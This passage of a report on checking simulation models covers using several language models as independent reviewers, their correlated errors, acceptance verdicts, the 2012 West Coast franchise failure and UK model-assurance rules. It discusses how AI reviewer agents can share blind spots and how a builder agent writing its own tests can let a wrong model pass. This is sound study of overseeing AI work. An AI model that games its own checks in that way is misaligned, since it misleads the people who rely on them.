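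Using a different language model as reviewer has the most evidence, but the results are mixed. It clearly helped in the programming study. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false statements. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models' judgements.

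Including weaker models adds independent votes but does not necessarily improve decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. Three of the leading models alone reached 93.3%.

It is better to choose AI reviewers by measured differences between them than by which company made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 language models by how well a program could jointly compress their answers to open-ended prompts. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. A team that has planted faults in a simulation model can measure shared errors more directly by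 counting the planted faults that both reviewers miss.

Withholding the builder's reasoning prevents the reviewer from adopting it. There is some reason to do this, since a description that explained a missing effect raised AutoCred's score in the earlier test. But none of the studies here measures whether withholding the reasoning helps a reviewer find more faults, and it can't remove a misconception the reviewer already has. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, some 3,000 miles apart, and still made the same mistakes.

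Giving reviewers separate duties can make them look at different things. For example, one can compare the model with the request while another tests its behaviour. The sepsis task shows the risk of dividing the work without making anyone responsible for the whole. No study in this report tests whether separate duties reduce the errors that several reviewers miss in simulation models.

The evidence for executable tests is stronger. Balance checks and comparisons with known solutions give the same result whichever language model runs them, and in the study of material models, giving Kimi's Inspector such tests clearly helped. The expected results need to come from a source outside the builder's reasoning, such as a conservation law, a formula or hospital records. If the agent that builds the model misunderstands the request and also writes the tests, a wrong model can pass them. Knight and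 Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same things as programmers.

A team can also ask reviewers about a statement and its opposite, which exposes some shared errors even when the team doesn't know the right answers. If two reviewers both accept that a longer average stay raises the peak number of patients and, when asked separately, both accept that a longer stay lowers the peak, each has made at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had both labelled true, depending on the conditions. The rest were consistent errors, which this method can't detect.

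A person is most useful for checking the specification, because a wrong or ambiguous one may mislead every agent in the same way. The evidence is indirect. Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to an ambiguous specification, and in the factory study the agents had nobody to ask whether demand had already doubled. People share misconceptions too, so the person should know something the agents don't, such as what the health authority means by a "bed". The person should also write down roughly what answer they expect before seeing the model's result.

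## Deciding whether the model may be used

Once the team has finished testing, somebody has to turn the results into a decision. There are four possible verdicts:

- **Accept:** the model met every criterion over the whole range of conditions it has to cover.
- **Accept for a narrower use:** it met the criteria under some conditions, and the users can keep to those.
- **Return:** it has a fault that the builder can probably repair, such as a missing flow.
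- **Reject:** its structure can't answer the question, or nobody can collect the necessary evidence in time.

Restricting a model to a narrower use works only if its users can tell when they have gone outside it. For example, a hospital can check whether the average stay is under 11 days, but it can't check a condition as vague as "only if the assumptions hold".

Whoever decides whether the model may be used needs a record of each check that shows what the team tested, what it did not test, the result and who judged it. Sargent recommends a similar table that also gives the reason for choosing each technique and the evaluators' confidence in the conclusion, usually as low, medium or high. It is easy to leave out what the team did not test, but a reader may then assume that "comparison with data: passed" covers conditions for which there were no data.

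### Who decides

Developers often decide whether their own model is valid. Sargent thinks it is usually better to leave the decision to the users, who follow the tests at each stage, or to a team independent of both developers and users. Work by such a team is called independent verification and validation (IV&V).

Accreditation is the project sponsor's official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. According to Law, the US Department of Defense requires it mainly because someone has to take responsibility for using a model when lives and large sums of money may depend on it. The sponsor is responsible for the decision to use the model, even if an independent team judges whether it is valid.

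An outside team has no stake in finishing the project on time, and people are more likely to believe its verdict. Sargent recommends one when the decision is expensive or risky, or when the public has to accept the result. Using an outside team costs more and takes longer, since its members must first understand what the model is for.

The cost of an outside review depends partly on when it takes place. If the outside team works alongside the developers, it can hold the model at each stage until it passes. Sargent prefers this arrangement. He cites a 1986 account of energy model reviews, which concluded that completely evaluating a finished model was extremely costly and slow for what it achieved. For a finished model he therefore advises outsiders to evaluate only the checks the developers have already done. That is sensible if the developers kept good records, but otherwise the outsiders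 have little to evaluate.

### The order of the checks

The experts should have reviewed the assumptions before anyone wrote code. After that, a practical order starts with the checks that take almost no effort.

| Step | Check | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build the model and run it briefly | Return the error message to the builder |
| 2 | Automatically check units, connections, balances and negative values | Find the cause; don't just loosen the tolerance |
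| 3 | Compare with known answers and halve the time step | Repair the program and go back to step 1 |
| 4 | Test extreme conditions and relations between scenarios | Trace the result, then correct the model or the expectation and record why |
| 5 | Have someone who knows the system compare the model with the request | Settle the point with the client; if the conceptual model changes, start again |
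| 6 | Compare with data the team has held back | Look for the cause in every earlier stage, and find new data for the next test |
| 7 | For a high-risk decision, build a second model or bring in outsiders | Explain the disagreement before anyone uses the model |

This order saves money. It also protects two resources that are hard to replace: experts' limited patience for models with trivial faults, and held-back data, which may be good for only one independent test.

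The factory study showed that the quick checks can't replace the later ones. If the team is short of time, it should shorten the other steps before step 5, because a model built for the wrong question can pass the first four steps.

### The InterCity West Coast franchise

In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport announced that it intended to let the company First run trains on the West Coast Main Line for more than 13 years. Virgin, a rival bidder, challenged the decision for weeks before the department cancelled the competition on 3 October because of serious technical flaws. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), by a non-executive member of the department's board, explains what happened.

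The department was worried that the winning bidder might become insolvent and abandon the trains, so it could require a bidder's parent company to promise a loan. Officials used a model with 500 economic scenarios to set the size of the loan. The published method was to increase the loan until the risk of default was acceptable. Internally, the limit was default in 22 of the 500 scenarios, or 4.4%.

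Officials had built this model for something else, namely to set the terms on which the department and the train company would share the risk of a weak economy. Two errors made the loans it calculated for the bidders much too small:

- **Prices:** the model gave its results in 2010 prices, but officials read them as amounts in the money of later years. At 3% inflation, £100 million in 2010 prices is about £150 million in 2024. The inquiry found that this mistake understated the loans by nearly 50%.
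- **Reaction to the economy:** the model assumed that revenue falls by about 1.4% when national income falls by 1%. The department had told bidders it would use 1.8% when adjusting their forecasts for risk. With that figure, some loans would have had to be two to three times as large as those the department requested. With the loans it did request, the risk of default could have been about 30%.

A units check would have exposed the first error if the price year had been part of the unit, because "2010 pounds" and "2024 pounds" are different units. A sensitivity test would have exposed the second. An internal paper, probably from January 2012, had already warned that a stronger link between the economy and demand would require loans that bidders probably couldn't provide, but the department kept the lower figure in the model.

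The organisation of the work made such errors hard to catch. The analysts who developed the model seem to have believed that it was not their job to check whether its results made sense. Officials remembered internal reviews of the model, but the inquiry found no documents describing them and no record of an audit. In July 2012 a government review team from outside the department gave the competition a "green" rating. The team had not looked at how the department calculated the loans, yet senior officials relied heavily on the rating. A record of what the team had not examined might have prevented this.

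Better modelling alone might not have saved the competition, because the committee that set the loans departed from the published method and used its own judgement. It asked for £190 million from First and £40 million from Virgin, and the inquiry found that it had treated the two bidders inconsistently.

City A.M.'s *West Coast failures could cost even more* reports that the department had spent £1.9 million on the competition, £2.7 million on preparing its legal defence and £4.3 million on advice afterwards, and had promised to reimburse the bidders £40 million. In UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee said the total was at least £50 million, not counting the cost of delayed investment. The department had tried to save money by doing without general financial advisers, whom it had used for most earlier franchises.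 Its most senior official conceded that this was "penny wise and pound foolish".

### How British practice changed

The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments check their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) counted just under 500 models that departments considered critical to their work. About a third had gone through an internal or external audit. Macpherson did not treat this as a failure, because a full audit would be excessive for many models.

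The review recommended that every critical model have one named senior owner. Before anyone uses the model, the owner confirms that the checks were appropriate, that users understand the model's limits and that the proposed use is suitable. The owner doesn't have to be a modeller but must know what to ask. If the owner can't confirm all three, the department should not use the model until the problem is fixed. Advice based on a model should also summarise how it was checked, so that a minister can tell whether the checks were done.

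Guidance for the whole government followed in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), divides the work among four roles:

| Role | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Commissioner | Requests the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose |
| Analyst | Designs the analysis, carries it out and tests it |
| Assurer | Reviews the analyst's tests and adds others where necessary |
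| Approver | Scrutinises the work of both and confirms that the checking was adequate |

One person may fill several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. They can work for the same department, which costs much less than hiring an outside firm. A team may fill a role, but one individual must be accountable for it. A reviewer agent could therefore do much of the assurer's work, but a person would still have to be accountable for it.

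The guidance also calls for logs of assumptions, decisions and data, and a short statement of the checks and known limitations. If there was too little time for proper checking, this must be included in the statement. When the risk from an error is high, the department must add checks, or consider stopping the work or transferring the risk. If it goes ahead anyway, the commissioner should fully understand the risk. The same assessment applies to AI and other models whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

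Some departments practise finding faults. The energy department, for example, trains staff on a deliberately sabotaged model. Errors still get through. The Department for Education's own checks missed one in its school funding figures for 2024–25, and the department then published an independent review of what had gone wrong.

### What to repeat after a change

An acceptance applies to one version of a model, used for one purpose. The table gives a reasonable minimum to repeat when something changes.

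| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Code, solver or software library | All automatic checks and the saved baseline; also the comparison with data if results change by more than rounding |
| Input data or parameters | Data checks and behavioural tests at the new values; also the comparison with data if the values leave the tested range |
| Intended use | The statement of use and the acceptance criteria, then every check they require |
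| The real system | The review of assumptions, and a comparison with recent records |

According to HM Treasury, a model's calculations usually need a full audit only once, but each use needs a quicker check that the results are reasonable. This saves a lot of work while the code stays the same. If an AI agent rewrites the model for every request, the earlier audit no longer covers the model's calculations. The record should therefore identify the exact version that the team tested.

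Changes in the real system, such as a hospital sending patients home earlier, are easy to miss because the model itself has not changed. Sargent recommends a schedule of reviews for any model that stays in use.

Each new use of a model needs its own approval decision, even if the code and data are the same. The Treasury review warns that it is "dangerously tempting to assume" that a model which suited one project will suit a similar one. The franchise model's figure of 1.4 matched the contract terms that the model was built to set, but it conflicted with what the department had told bidders about the loans.

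The hospital model has a similar limitation. Suppose 700 people need a bed and the town has 600. The model still applies the normal death rate of 15% to the 100 people without one. This doesn't affect the number of beds needed at that moment, so the model can be good enough for ordering beds. But if the authority used it to estimate how many lives extra beds would save, the estimate would be zero.

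### The verdict on the hospital-bed model

This is how the completed record might look. The results from the earlier outbreaks and the list of judges are invented.

| Check | Result | Not tested | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Admissions times average stay within 5% of the patient count | Whether national data on who needs a bed fit this town | Hospital records manager |
| Equations and units | Every term matches a reviewed assumption | Age differences | Second modeller |
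| Balances | Total constant to a millionth of a person; no negative stocks | Whether the rates are right | Software; second modeller read the log |
| Time step | Halving it changes the peak by less than 0.1% | – | Software |
| Extreme conditions | No new infections without contacts; about 2,390 patients if nobody leaves | People avoiding contact out of fear | Ward doctor |
| Boundary | Fails: 30,000 outside patients raise the peak to about 900 | Outsiders whose epidemic comes later | Health authority |
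| Two earlier outbreaks | Peaks 2% too low and 3% too high; dates within 4 days; admissions within 10% | Stays under 8 or over 11 days; β below 0.35 or above 0.45 | Modeller from a neighbouring authority |

The model can't be accepted for the full range in the original criteria, because the two outbreaks cover only part of it. It also fails if the hospital serves people from outside the town. Neither problem is a reason to reject it for the town's own residents, so the verdict is acceptance for a narrower use:

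> The authority may use this version to estimate how many residents will need a general bed at the peak, if cases double every 2.8 to 4.6 days early in the epidemic and the average stay is 8 to 11 days. The authority may not use it for deaths, intensive care, school closures or patients from outside the town. The director of public health will review this decision after the first three weeks of an epidemic, or after one year.

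The verdict gives doubling times because the authority can observe them. They correspond to a β between 0.45 and 0.35 if people are infectious for five days on average. Accepting the values between those of the two outbreaks is still a judgement, but a fairly safe one because nothing in the equations changes abruptly within that range.

The authority can accept the model without accepting the figure of 700 beds. With β at 0.45 and an average stay of ten days, the model gives a peak of about 840. If the authority knows only to within 20% what fraction of cases need a bed, it should plan for about 1,000. It can open only 780, so it has to find more beds or openly accept the risk of a shortage.
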